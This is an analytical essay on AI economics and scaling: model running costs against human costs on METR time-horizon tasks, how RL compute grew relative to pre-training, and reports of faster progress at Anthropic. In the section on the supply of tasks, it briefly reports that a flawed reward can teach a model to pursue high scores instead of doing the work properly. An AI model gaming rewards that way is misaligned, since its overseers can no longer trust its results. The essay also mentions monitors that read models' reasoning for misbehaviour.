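If a new model uses more inference compute per token than an older one, it can score higher with the same number of tokens for that reason alone. Ord's method would count that improvement as part of the RL boost. A fair comparison of such models would have to hold inference compute or running cost fixed instead of the number of tokens.

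## Benchmark cost records: are longer tasks bought with higher running costs?

Longer tasks cost more whether an AI model or a person does them. In METR's records, leading models complete tasks near their time horizons for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that share has not risen as horizons have grown. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord reached a more pessimistic conclusion from one of METR's charts, but that chart shows spending limits, which can be far higher than the cost of a typical task.

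A model's hourly cost is its running cost for a task divided by the hours a person would need for it. Its cost ratio is that running cost divided by the cost of paying a person to do the task. If a model costs $6 to run on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $3, even if it finishes in ten minutes. If the person costs $120 an hour, the cost ratio is 2.5%.

If longer horizons require the cost of running a model to rise relative to what a person would cost for the same task, their growth will slow once the two costs are about equal. Models can cost more on longer tasks without becoming less competitive, as long as the ratio between the two costs stays the same.

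### How Ord reads hourly costs from METR's chart

Ord had good reason to suspect that running costs were rising, because since GPT-2, models have grown about 4,000-fold in size and now write about 100,000 times as many tokens per task. METR's total spending can't show whether he was right, because METR runs each model until its performance stops improving, and sometimes long after that.

METR's report on GPT-5 included a more useful chart, which plots time horizon against the spending limit per task on logarithmic axes. METR ran each model once with a large token budget. It then recalculated the horizon for each lower spending limit, counting every run that had not finished within the limit as a failure.

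The line for people is nearly straight because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. The models' curves rise and then flatten as extra spending adds less.

If $h(c)$ is the horizon at spending limit $c$, Ord takes the hourly cost to be $c/h(c)$. On METR's chart, points with the same hourly cost lie on a line with a slope of 1. A model's "sweet spot" is the point where its curve touches the line with the lowest hourly cost it can reach. Below the sweet spot, 1% more money lengthens the horizon by more than 1%, and above it by less. Ord also marks a "saturation point", where lengthening the horizon by 1% takes 10% more money. Ord acknowledges that the choice of 10% is somewhat arbitrary, but it roughly matches where the curves visibly flatten.

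| | Hourly cost lower on the curve | Hourly cost higher on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 at its full horizon of 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | $13 on 45-minute tasks | $120 on two-hour tasks |
| Grok 4, from xAI | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 where its plateau begins |
| People | $120 | $120 |

By these figures, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task, about 25 times as much for a horizon 2.7 times as long. At its full horizon, o3 costs almost three times as much as a person and fails half the time.

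Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at their sweet spots and at their saturation points. Ord considers this moderate evidence that unsustainable growth in inference compute has partly driven METR's trend. If so, practical uses of AI agents will fall further behind the headline horizons, because each new horizon will at first cost too much to use.

The prices are uncertain because METR estimated the costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an expensive model. Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower, so he advised against relying on the finding that these models cost as much as people. In a later METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars, OpenAI's models are closer to the others, although longer horizons still go with more tokens. Ord also had only a few models and did not plot their hourly costs against release dates, so his analysis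 does not directly measure a trend over time.

### Spending more on a task, or doing a longer task

A higher bill can mean that a model spends more on the same work, or that it does more work. Ryan Greenblatt separates the two in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*. Suppose a person costs $100 an hour, and two new models both quadruple an older model's horizon:

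| | Task length | Model's cost | Human cost | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 1 hour | $5 | $100 | 5% |
| New model A | 4 hours | $20 | $400 | 5% |
| New model B | 4 hours | $80 | $400 | 20% |

Model A costs four times as much per task as the older model, but its cost relative to a person's is the same, so its developer could repeat that improvement many times. Repeating model B's improvement once would raise its cost to 80% of a person's, and repeating it twice would raise it to 320%.

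Greenblatt suggests that on tasks with easily checked answers, using eight times as much inference compute may double the horizon over a wide range. Each doubling would then quadruple the ratio of model cost to human cost, because the model's cost rises eightfold while the human cost only doubles. Four such doublings would multiply the ratio by 256, an increase that would be easy to see in METR's records.

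Greenblatt suspected that most progress in 2025 resembled model A, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably relied on much more inference compute relative to human cost. Redwood Research's charts illustrate the distinction with invented data, so they are not evidence of which kind of progress took place.

Token counts provide some evidence of how running costs grow with task length. In *More compute, more capability*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found the fewest tokens any model had used to solve each of 211 METR software tasks and 78 of its own hacking tasks. These minimum counts grew with roughly the 0.7 to 1.0 power of the time the tasks take people. At a constant price per token, an exponent of 1 means that the token cost per hour of human working time is the same for short and long tasks, while an exponent of 0.7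 means that it halves when tasks are ten times as long.

The rough examples given with these exponents suggest a steeper relationship. AISI estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. Even an increase from 9,000 tokens for a minute to one billion for a 40-hour week implies an exponent of about 1.5. With that exponent, a task ten times as long has about three times the cost ratio. The fitted exponents deserve more weight for tasks of up to several hours, where there are many results, but they may not hold for tasks that take weeks.

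AISI's range is also above about 0.6, the exponent beyond which the earlier estimate implies that companies can generate fewer RL rewards each year. At an exponent of 0.7, the compute needed for each reward would grow fivefold a year, while training compute would grow fourfold. This comparison is rough because attempts during training may use far more tokens than the cheapest successful run.

### The cost ratio in METR's run records

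METR's public records include token counts for individual runs, so each task's cost can be calculated without relying on spending limits. A 2026 reanalysis of these records selected each leading model's successful runs on tasks 0.79 to 1.29 times as long as that model's 50% time horizon. It divided the estimated cost of each run by METR's figure for the human cost of the same task.

The median cost ratio for current models was about 3%, or $3.60 if a person costs $120 an hour. The ratio did not trend upward as horizons grew from minutes to hours, so the increase in cost per task looks like model A's progress in the example above.

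In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR's Rein similarly estimated that models were at least ten times cheaper than qualified people on the longer tasks, even with a limit of around 8 million tokens per task. The host put that at about six Bibles' worth of text. Models use the tokens to reason at length before each action and, in many of METR's scaffolds, to propose several actions and choose the best.

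The reanalysis also tested whether horizons would have grown more slowly if users had refused to pay more than a small fraction of human cost. For each model, it estimated an affordable time horizon, the longest task on which the model has at least a 50% chance of both succeeding and staying within the spending limit. The probability for a task of length $t$ is

$$P(\text{success and affordable} \mid t) = P(\text{success} \mid t) \times P(\text{affordable} \mid \text{success}, t)$$

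Each factor has its own logistic curve because, as tasks get longer, success becomes less likely but a larger share of successes falls within the limit.

Cost limits have made little difference to how fast the affordable horizon has grown since 2024. It has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, or grown 12-fold to 16-fold a year, whether the limit was a quarter, an eighth or 1/32 of human cost, or there was no limit. At 80% reliability, it has doubled every 2.8 to 3.1 months.

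The result for the strictest limit, 1/32 (3.1%), depends on fewer models because that limit is very close to the typical cost ratio. If half of a model's successes near its horizon cost more than the limit, its chance of an affordable success there is only 25%, and its affordable horizon is much shorter or does not exist. The remaining trend is therefore based on the cheaper models. Still, if rising cost ratios had been driving progress, the horizons of these models should have grown noticeably more slowly.

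A token limit that is the same for every task, by contrast, cuts off the longest tasks first, and newer models are the ones most likely to solve those tasks. When AISI raised the limit on its hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the 80% horizon of the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14. Growth in the horizon over the previous year was also about 60% faster at the higher limit. The result shows that evaluators need higher token limits as horizons grow, but it does not show that models use more tokens per hour of human work.

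METR's token limit could cause the same problem. If an hour-long task takes a few million tokens, a limit of 8 million could stop a model partway through a task that takes a person a full day. METR would then underestimate the best models' horizons.

### Why Ord's figures are so much higher

In the reanalysis, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. Under Ord's method, a horizon in that range requires a spending limit above $10.

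The limit is so high because a model's horizon depends on all its results, including those on much longer tasks. When the limit rises above $10, GPT-5 can finish more tasks that take people 4 to 16 hours. These extra successes raise the fitted curve and move GPT-5's 50% horizon from about two hours towards METR's updated estimate of 3.5 hours. Ord's method divides the limit needed for the longer tasks by the shorter horizon, even though the cost of a two-hour task has not changed.

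Suppose running a model always costs $3 for each hour a task would take a human, and the model has a two-hour horizon with no spending limit. It also completes some eight-hour tasks, which cost $24 each. If the chart counts those successes only once the limit reaches $24, a two-hour horizon seems to require $24, or $12 per hour, which is four times the true cost. The gap widens if costs vary between runs, because the limit has to cover the expensive ones.

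A simplified version of the method, applied to METR's run records, gave hourly costs of $5 to $59, depending on the model. These were 9 to 64 times the median hourly costs of successful runs near each model's horizon. The simplified version used the spending needed to reach 95% of a model's full horizon instead of Ord's saturation point, so these factors do not apply exactly to his figures. But an overstatement that varies sevenfold between models could easily create a false trend or hide a real one.

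Mean hourly costs, which matter more for a company's total bill, were also far below the figures from the spending limits, so the choice of average does not explain the gap. Ord's upward trend also depended heavily on o3 and GPT-5, the two models with doubtful prices. The run records are better evidence on hourly costs, and they contradict the conclusion that METR's trend relied on unsustainable spending.

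### How far to trust the 3% figure

The biggest weakness of the 3% figure is that it counts only successful runs. If models succeed mainly on cheap tasks, the tasks they fail could cost much more to complete. Adding the failed runs raised the median cost ratios of o1-preview, o1 and o3, whose failed runs were also expensive, but hardly changed those of most other models. This only partly answers the objection, because a failed run doesn't show how much more a success would have cost.

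Tasks at each model's 80% horizon provide a better check because the model completes most of them, so selection can have less effect. Cost ratios were still well below 1 and did not rise over time, although o1-preview and o1 were again notably expensive.

OpenAI's first reasoning models therefore seem to have cost more to run than later models for the same human work. This fits the earlier finding that early reasoning models improved mostly by producing much more text. It suggests that higher spending contributed to the first gains from reasoning, but not that cost ratios had to keep rising to sustain later growth.

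The cost estimates are also approximate. The records give only a total token count for each run, but developers charge different prices for the tokens a model reads and those it writes. The reanalysis used the average of the two prices, and its estimates roughly matched the recorded costs of the few runs that had them. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it used a reseller's prices, which were twice Anthropic's. Errors of this size could hide a modest rise in the ratio of model cost to human cost, but they would not raise it from 3% to near 100%.

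The cost per attempt also excludes retries and checking. A model with a 50% chance of success needs two attempts on average, which raises the cost ratio from 3% to 6%. On a task four times as long as the model's horizon, the chance of success is about 20%, so it would need five attempts on average, raising the ratio to 15%. Retries probably help less than this, because models tend to get the same result each time they try a task.

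METR's programs check results, but in ordinary work a person often has to. If checking an attempt takes a tenth of the time a person would need to do the task, each attempt costs 13% of the human cost instead of 3%. Two attempts then cost 26%, and five cost 65%. Most of this pays for human checking, so checking could make long tasks uneconomic well before the model's running costs do.

A flat cost ratio does not rule out inference compute as a cause of faster growth, because as computation gets cheaper, a developer can use more of it per hour of human work at the same price. The records are evidence against explaining the growth by rising spending relative to the cost of human work, but they are much weaker evidence of how much additional computation contributed.

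### What higher spending could still add

If a model costs 3% as much as a person, users could spend about 33 times as much on it per hour of human work before the two cost the same. In Greenblatt's example, doubling the horizon takes eight times as much inference compute, so the cost per hour of human work rises fourfold. The 33-fold margin would therefore allow about 2.5 doublings, making the horizon almost six times as long. That is about nine months' growth at the 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues report.

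Such spending would lengthen horizons beyond METR's trend, since that trend did not depend on rising cost ratios. But the gain would happen only once, so a company that relied on it for a year of fast horizon growth would then need better models to continue that growth.

Very long tasks could use up this room sooner. According to AXRP, Rein expected them to become expensive as models get better at using more compute, and thought it important to measure success and cost together. AISI notes that on MirrorCode, an Epoch AI test in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to a billion tokens on work that would take an engineer weeks. At $5 per million tokens, a billion tokens would cost $5,000, about 52% of the $9,600 cost of two weeks of human work at $120 an hour.

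At $1 per million tokens, the cost ratio would be about 10%. Many developers discount text their systems have already processed, so the price per token can fall well below the standard rate when a model rereads the same text. Whether work lasting weeks is still cheap therefore depends on details that hardly matter when the ratio is 3%.

### Falling prices for the same capability

The newest models can be expensive even while any given level of capability gets cheaper. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks had required more expensive models. Measuring how long a high price lasts requires tracking the cheapest way to reach the same score over time.

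Ord's analysis used only models that were among the best when they came out. Epoch AI responds that later models can reach the same result at a lower cost. In April 2025, o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, used about 43 million output tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 on a low reasoning setting needed about 5 million, almost nine times fewer. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell about threefold. At that pace, the cost of the same result would fall about fivefold in a year.

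These savings come partly from training small models to imitate the reasoning of larger ones, and partly from newer models often reasoning more concisely. Better software and chips also reduce the cost of each token. Epoch AI estimated an overall fall in cost of roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year. At the faster rate, a task that cost $50,000 when a model first completed it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 a year after that.

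*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a larger analysis, found an even faster decline. Across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, the lowest cost of reaching a given score fell about 47% each quarter, or 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, for example, fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in less than 18 months.

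Prices fell fastest soon after a model first reached a score, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability before competitors catch up. A high price at release may therefore be a particularly poor guide to the price a year later.

However, none of the five benchmarks measures long software tasks, and Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones often do better on benchmarks than in general use. Models below a certain size may also be unable to act reliably over many steps. The price of completing a day-long software project could therefore fall more slowly than the price of answering a science question.

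Falling prices would greatly shorten the delay that Ord expects between a model reaching a horizon and people being able to afford to use it on tasks of that length. He puts o3's cost at $350 an hour, 2.9 times the human cost. If the price fell 13-fold a year, it would reach the human level in about five months. If it fell 5-fold a year, it would take about eight months.

The delay would still grow if hourly costs at release kept rising. Suppose horizons and hourly costs at release both grew tenfold a year. Even with prices falling 13-fold a year, each year of progress would add almost 11 months to the delay. The headline horizon would double every 3.6 months, but the longest horizon available at human cost would double about every seven months, the same as METR's original trend.

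## Compute accounts: how much room for cheap scale-ups was left

RL compute could grow very fast in 2024 and 2025 because it started as a tiny part of the cost of training. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had probably used up most of that room to grow. Their RL compute can now grow little faster than their total compute, or about three- to fourfold a year. That would probably slow the growth of time horizons, but better algorithms should keep them growing.

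### The arithmetic of a small start

Let $r$ be RL compute divided by pre-training compute. If a company keeps pre-training compute fixed and multiplies RL compute by $k$, its total training compute grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1+kr}{1+r}$$

When RL compute is 1% of pre-training compute, a tenfold increase in RL compute raises the total by only 9%, from 1.01 to 1.1 times pre-training compute. When the two are equal, the same increase raises the total 5.5 times, from 2 to 11 times pre-training compute. Beyond that, the total grows almost as fast as RL compute.

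The last column below shows how much a company could increase RL compute if its total training compute grew fourfold and all the extra went to RL.

| RL compute as a share of pre-training compute | Growth in total from ten times more RL | Growth in RL that a fourfold larger total allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.09 times | 304 times |
| 10% | 1.8 times | 34 times |
| 100% | 5.5 times | 7 times |
| 1,000% | 9.2 times | 4.3 times |

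Ord estimates that by October 2025 companies had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, another millionfold increase in RL compute would multiply the total cost by about 500,000.

Early RL scale-ups were worth their cost even though each tenfold increase in compute brought only a modest improvement. By Ord's rule of thumb, ten times more RL compute lets a model reach the same score with about a third of the tokens, which cuts inference costs by 68%. If RL starts at 1% of pre-training compute, that saving covers the extra training when the company spends 13% as much on running the model as on training it. If RL starts at parity with pre-training, the company would have to spend 6.6 times as much on running the model as on training it. With newer RL methods that saved 90% of the tokens, it would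 still have to spend five times as much.

### Epoch AI's forecast of a slowdown

*How far can reasoning models scale?*, by Epoch AI's Josh You (May 2025), used this arithmetic to forecast a slowdown in RL scaling. OpenAI's tenfold increase from o1 to o3 had come within months. If RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, the article argued, it would reach the limit set by total training compute within about a year and could then grow only as fast as the total, about fourfold a year.

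Suppose RL compute starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, while total training compute grows fourfold a year and pre-training compute stays fixed. RL then uses up all the growth in total compute after about nine months, or after three months if it starts at 10%. The forecast therefore depends little on the starting point, which outsiders did not know.

The argument strongly supports a limit on RL compute. It supports conclusions about capabilities less well, because it does not establish how much of the improvement came from the extra compute.

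### How close companies were to parity

Ord's figures of 1% for o1 and 10% for o3 are illustrations, because OpenAI removed the absolute amounts of compute from its charts. But Ord reports a widespread belief that o3's RL used much less compute than its pre-training, which took about $10^{25}$ operations.

DeepSeek has published firmer numbers. RL training for R1-Zero took roughly 100,000 GPU-hours, about 4% of the 2.66 million the company reported for pre-training its base model, DeepSeek-V3. For DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, the company reported that post-training, which includes RL, cost more than 10% as much as pre-training.

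xAI seems to have reached parity first. A chart in its launch video for Grok 4, in July 2025, showed about as much compute for RL as for pre-training. A bar in a launch video is thin evidence, but xAI trained the model on 200,000 GPUs, so it clearly had the hardware for a very large RL run.

Ord thought the other leading companies had more room to scale up RL. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, February 2026), he estimated that their RL compute could grow about tenfold before matching pre-training, and about tenfold again after that. He based the second tenfold increase on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. That model used about ten times more pre-training compute than its predecessor, which showed that a run of that size was possible.

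Starting from 10%, the first tenfold increase in RL compute would raise total training compute 1.8-fold, and the second would raise it a further 5.5-fold. Together they would multiply RL compute by 100 and total training compute by ten. If each tenfold increase in RL compute doubled the time horizon, as the conversion from OpenAI's mathematics curves suggests, the two increases would supply only about seven months of growth in total at the recent pace.

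Ord expected only a slight slowdown in 2026 and a noticeable one from 2027. He allowed for engineering improvements, a large delivery of new chips and more spending on inference, and he did not rule out that a new way of using compute would take over as gains from the current ones shrink. Overall, he guessed that compute scaling, which had driven much of AI progress since 2020, would become about half as important.

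### RL's share of company compute in 2026

A later estimate suggests that the room for cheap scale-ups disappeared quickly. Lambert's November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, showed SemiAnalysis's breakdown of all the compute that Anthropic and OpenAI use. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2026, pre-training fell from 67% of the total to 7%, while post-training and RL rose from 5% to 55%. SemiAnalysis is an outside firm, and its figures for the later quarters are projections.

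Total compute also grew over those 11 quarters. Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. At those rates, total spending would have grown 20- to 45-fold over the period, and spending on post-training and RL 230- to 500-fold. That works out at 7- to 10-fold a year. (The compute itself grew faster, because newer chips do more calculation per dollar.)

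RL's rising share contributed a factor of about 2.4 to that yearly growth, and very little of that contribution can continue. If the two companies stopped pre-training and moved all of its compute to post-training, post-training compute would grow by only 13%. The rest of their compute goes to other work, including serving paying customers. Growth in RL spending should therefore now fall to about three- or fourfold a year, much in line with You's 2025 prediction.

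These shares describe whole companies, while Ord's ratio describes the training of a single model. A company can pre-train one model and then run RL on it many times, including in experiments that never lead to a product. Lambert also describes a recipe that became common in 2026, in which developers use RL to train several specialist models and then train one final model to imitate them. A company could therefore use eight times as much compute for RL as for pre-training overall, even if no model's final run had that ratio.

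The split is also hard to reconcile with Ord's view of how companies should divide their compute. If each doubling of a kind of compute brings a fixed gain, companies should give each kind a share proportional to its gain. Ord suggested that this might mean a ratio of 3:1:2 for pre-training, RL and inference. In SemiAnalysis's figures, post-training uses about eight times as much compute as pre-training, so either the companies gain far more from RL than Ord supposed or they are dividing their compute badly. Limited supplies of good text for pre-training could explain part of the difference, as could the large amount of RL research that never reaches a final model.

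Total compute could still grow faster for a while if the leading companies took a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and less a year earlier. Raising that share to half would multiply OpenAI's compute by three to five, on top of growth in the world's supply. But OpenAI would have to outbid everyone else for the chips, so this would not be as cheap as the first scale-ups.

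### Did each company get its boost at a different time?

The leading companies may have gone through their cheap scale-ups at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that the 2024 acceleration in the Epoch Capabilities Index came from OpenAI. Anthropic's progress did not speed up in 2024 but roughly doubled in pace in late 2025, so each company sped up once, by about the same factor.

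A November 2026 comment suggests that Anthropic's later acceleration could be the same one-time gain from large-scale RL that OpenAI had a year earlier. The overall trend would then have stayed fast in 2026 partly because Anthropic took the lead while its RL compute was still growing quickly. The data are sparse, and AI help with research could instead explain Anthropic's change of pace. But if nostalgebraist is right, fast growth through 2026 is weaker evidence that the pace can continue after the RL scale-up ends, because the scale-up had not yet finished at every company.

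### Why long tasks use so much compute

More RL compute does not always produce more rewards. Lambert cites a Microsoft AI chart of a million attempts from one day of a production RL run. The median attempt took 7 minutes and a single turn for mathematics and science problems, but 93 minutes and 249 turns for software engineering. A company that moves from mathematics to software typically waits about 13 times as long for each result, though the chart does not show how much compute each attempt used.

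Long attempts also use more memory, because the system has to store information about everything the model has already read and written. When a simple program can't score the work, developers use another language model as the grader, which takes more compute. OpenAI also has models read other models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It put the overhead at about 20% of the inference compute being monitored.

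These compute requirements support the concern that each reward takes more compute as horizons grow. Part of the large increase in RL compute went to longer attempts and closer supervision, so the number of rewards grew more slowly than the compute.

### The supply of tasks

RL also needs tasks for the model to practise on. Each task requires an environment, meaning the software the model works in and a way to score the result. The supply of tasks matters because a model's performance eventually levels off if it keeps practising on the same problems, however much compute its developer adds, as Khatri and colleagues' training curves show.

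SemiAnalysis estimated in a July 2026 podcast that the leading companies' combined budgets for RL data were well over $10 billion for the year, according to 许's summary, *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*. The companies were willing to pay more than $10,000 for a single top-quality software task. Designing one can take an engineer days, because the instructions must be unambiguous and the scoring reliable.

If each task costs $10,000, $10 billion buys a million tasks. A task can also cost much more than the compute used to practise on it. If an attempt takes five million tokens at $1 per million, it would take 2,000 attempts to spend as much on compute as on the task. For the most expensive tasks, the budget for engineers could become a limit before the budget for chips does.

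Tasks also become less informative as models improve. Suppose a model passes a task half the time and time horizons double every 3.6 months. With METR's logistic curve and $\beta = 1$, a new model would pass the task 80% of the time after seven months and 94% after 14 months, when an attempt would provide at most about a third of a bit of information. The company would need new and longer tasks every year. If prices rose in proportion to task length while horizons grew tenfold, the same budget would buy only a tenth as many tasks.

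Prices need not rise that fast. Companies can use AI models to write and check tasks, and one environment can produce many variations. But adding environments carelessly does harm. Anthropic runs thousands of them, and one flawed reward can teach a model to pursue high scores instead of doing the work properly, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of a post by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan. Intense RL amplifies such flaws, so checking rewards matters more as RL compute grows.

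The supply of tasks could plausibly limit growth, but the evidence for this is much weaker than the evidence for a compute limit. High prices show that good tasks are scarce and that companies still expect large gains from more of them.

### Kaplan's case that algorithms mattered more

Kaplan (2026) argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years, which is the strongest reason to doubt that progress depends on ever-larger training runs. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training. That figure includes RL, according to a clarification from Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that backslashN (2026) relays in *backslashN's Shortform*.

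A training run of $10^{26}$ operations is small for a company of Anthropic's size. An H100, a common AI chip, can perform about $10^{15}$ operations a second. If training uses 40% of that capacity and the chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs about $140 million. By You's figures, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about 70 times as much. RL often uses chips less efficiently, but even at 10% of capacity the run would cost about $560 million, or 6% of the quarter's spending.

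So the limits on a single run were looser than the ratio of RL to pre-training compute suggests. Anthropic could have afforded a run ten times larger, at $1.4 billion to $5.6 billion, but not one a hundred times larger. It evidently found better uses for most of its compute. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all need it. According to 机器之心, he even thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any run exceeding $10^{26}$ operations.

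However, "most" models may not include the ones that matter most for the time-horizon trend. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov points out that the statement could be true even if Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more compute. METR's longest horizons come from models of that kind. Nesov guesses that Fable 5 took about $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations and that Anthropic's next large model might take five times that.

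### What pre-training loss adds

Kaplan's post also has better evidence on what RL contributed. Pre-training loss measures how badly a model predicts text before RL begins, so lower is better. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the AECI, scores the finished model. 机器之心 gives both figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
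| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose 22 points with almost no change in loss. This fits SemiAnalysis's claim that these models share a pre-trained model, and is good evidence that RL and the longer reasoning it made possible drove OpenAI's progress in that period. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 140.5.

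GPT-4.5 allows a rough comparison between scaling pre-training and scaling RL. It used about ten times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. The first round of reasoning RL raised the score by 15.5 points, and the next tenfold increase in RL compute, from o1 to o3, added 6.5. This second RL step added fewer points than the pre-training step, but it may have increased total training compute by only a tenth. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase in RL would multiply the total by 5.5, and much of RL's advantage in points per unit of compute would be gone. The reasoning models also wrote far more tokens than GPT-4.5, so their gains overstate the effect of training alone.

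In 2026, pre-training improved quickly too. OpenAI's loss has been falling about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025, as Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found from the company's figures for 13 models. Anthropic's loss fell from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.237 for Fable 5.2, whose AECI score was 179.4. (The two companies measure loss on different data, so only the trends are comparable.)

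This is a source of growth other than RL, and it may help explain GPT-6 Astra's large gain without written reasoning. Nesov guesses that new pre-training methods are worth about three times as much compute. However, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that METR found no matching acceleration in overall capabilities. OpenAI also measures loss on its own codebase, so the improvement could be larger for code than for other text.

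### What happens when RL compute slows

Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. A model that needed 600 units of training compute one year would need about 100 the next.

A simple calculation shows how much this could soften a slowdown in RL compute. The yearly growth in effective compute is the growth in compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. The calculation assumes that multiplying effective compute by a given factor always multiplies the horizon by the same amount. If RL compute grew tenfold a year during the fast period, effective compute grew 60-fold a year, and horizons doubled every 3.6 months. The other rows are calculated from these figures.

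| Yearly growth in RL compute | Yearly gain in efficiency | Doubling time of horizons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6 times | 3.6 months |
| 4 times | 6 times | 4.6 months |
| 4 times | 3 times | 5.9 months |
| None | 6 times | 8.2 months |

On these assumptions, the end of the cheap scale-up lengthens the doubling time by a month. Even with no further growth in RL compute, horizons would double almost as fast as they did before 2024. In this calculation, algorithms account for 44% of the fast growth. If Kaplan is right that algorithms dominated, their share was larger and the slowdown would be milder.

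The sixfold figure covers AI training in general, and RL on long software tasks could improve faster or slower. Some algorithmic gains also depend on scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a new design saves 10% at a small scale but is worth a fourfold increase in compute at a large one. If training runs stop growing, companies lose the part of their measured progress that came from using such designs at larger scales.

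Algorithmic progress also needs compute, since researchers have to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the pace of software progress as proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. With the same labour, quadrupling research compute makes progress 1.9 times as fast in this model. A company whose RL share has peaked can still triple or quadruple its researchers' compute every year. If growth in its total spending stalled, RL and the search for better algorithms would both slow.

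## Reports from inside AI companies: research speed and everyday tasks

Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, and METR thinks AI's help with research is now the main reason. If so, time horizons have a source of growth that does not depend on ever more RL compute. But Anthropic has withheld most of the key evidence, and agents at OpenAI and Google do much worse on everyday work than benchmark results suggest.

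### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw measures of pre-training and RL, the training compute used in each area, and scores for unreleased models, as METR explains in a passage quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI building better AI.)

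METR found that scores on Anthropic's capability index, the AECI, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Varying the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

The result depends partly on the unreleased models. Mowshowitz notes that with public models alone, one could argue that scores jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, and then kept rising at the old rate. The internal scores rule that out, but they don't rule out a jump combined with faster growth. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a reader who redrew METR's chart found that a jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. A one-time jump adds to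 one year's progress but doesn't speed up the next year's.

METR estimates the acceleration across all developers' models at only 1.4. This figure is more relevant to time horizons because METR's trend follows the best model from any company. METR gives two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later acceleration. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the competitors' scores could distort the figure for all developers.

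If the pace of progress had doubled everywhere, a task horizon that used to double every 3.6 months would now double every 1.8 months. METR's latest trend shows no sign of that, although a single line fitted to many models can hide a recent change.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If progress now runs at 1.9 times its old pace, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one.

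This attribution is much less certain than the acceleration itself. METR had no decisive evidence, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's contribution, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the first gains in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training.

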